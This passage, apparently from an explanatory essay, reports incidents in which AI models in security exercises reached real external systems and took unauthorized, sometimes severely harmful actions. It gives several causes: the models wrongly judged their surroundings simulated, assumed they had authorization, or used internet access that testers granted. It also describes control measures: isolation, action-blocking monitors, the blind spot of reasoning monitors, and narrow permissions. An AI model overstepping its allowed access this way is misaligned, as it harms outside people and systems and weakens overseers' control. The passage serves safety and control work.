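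That judgment was poor. Anthropic found two recurring faults, recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real. They took a different form in each of the three incidents that it studied in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real. It mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
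- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized this, the model went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it noticed the mistake. In most reruns, it carried on.

The prompts did not list which systems were part of the exercise, which makes Opus 4.7's assumption easier to understand, but the model should still have checked.

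Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no coordination with other models, and no goals beyond the assigned task. The models treated the exercise as more important than the people it might affect, which is a milder fault than plotting against them but still caused real harm. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first considered them closer to operational failures. It changed its assessment after the reruns and after reading the models' reasoning more closely.

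In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

### Can people still bound a general model?

A general-purpose model doesn't always need broad access. AlphaProof's neural network writes text, but the text has to be a proof step that Lean accepts. Google's Borg uses a function that AlphaEvolve wrote, but the function only ranks machines that Borg has already approved. Both safeguards work regardless of how the model represents its situation.

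The four incidents support isolating test environments. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, which is hard to dispute because the models had no other way to reach the outside systems. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records from its tests and training for signs of internet access. A model reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no further incidents of similar severity. This suggests that this kind of failure was rare, though the search can't show how models behave inside environments that stayed sealed.

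Software that monitors a model's actions can add a second barrier, and it is safer here than software that checks the model's explanations. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviors in the company's tests. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

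Exact checks keep out wrong answers, but they don't control what a model does while it searches. The secret text in a security exercise is as easy to check as a matrix scheme, since it either matches or doesn't, but that check did nothing to protect the systems the models entered. If a model with internet access searched for a proof, Lean could confirm the proof but not that the model had left other people's computers alone. People therefore need to give the model narrow permissions during the search as well as check its answer exactly.

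Isolation also rules out tasks that require outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it used that access to take unauthorized actions. When a task needs such access, permissions have to specify which systems the model may use and what it may do on each, and something other than the model has to enforce them.

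Even rare mistakes become likely across thousands of systems. If people or models set up 2,000 environments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed configuration error, the chance of at least one error is about 86%. Many of those systems may need no more access than MuZero-RC, which sends the encoder one number per frame. An error there could do little damage if the program that receives the number accepts nothing else.
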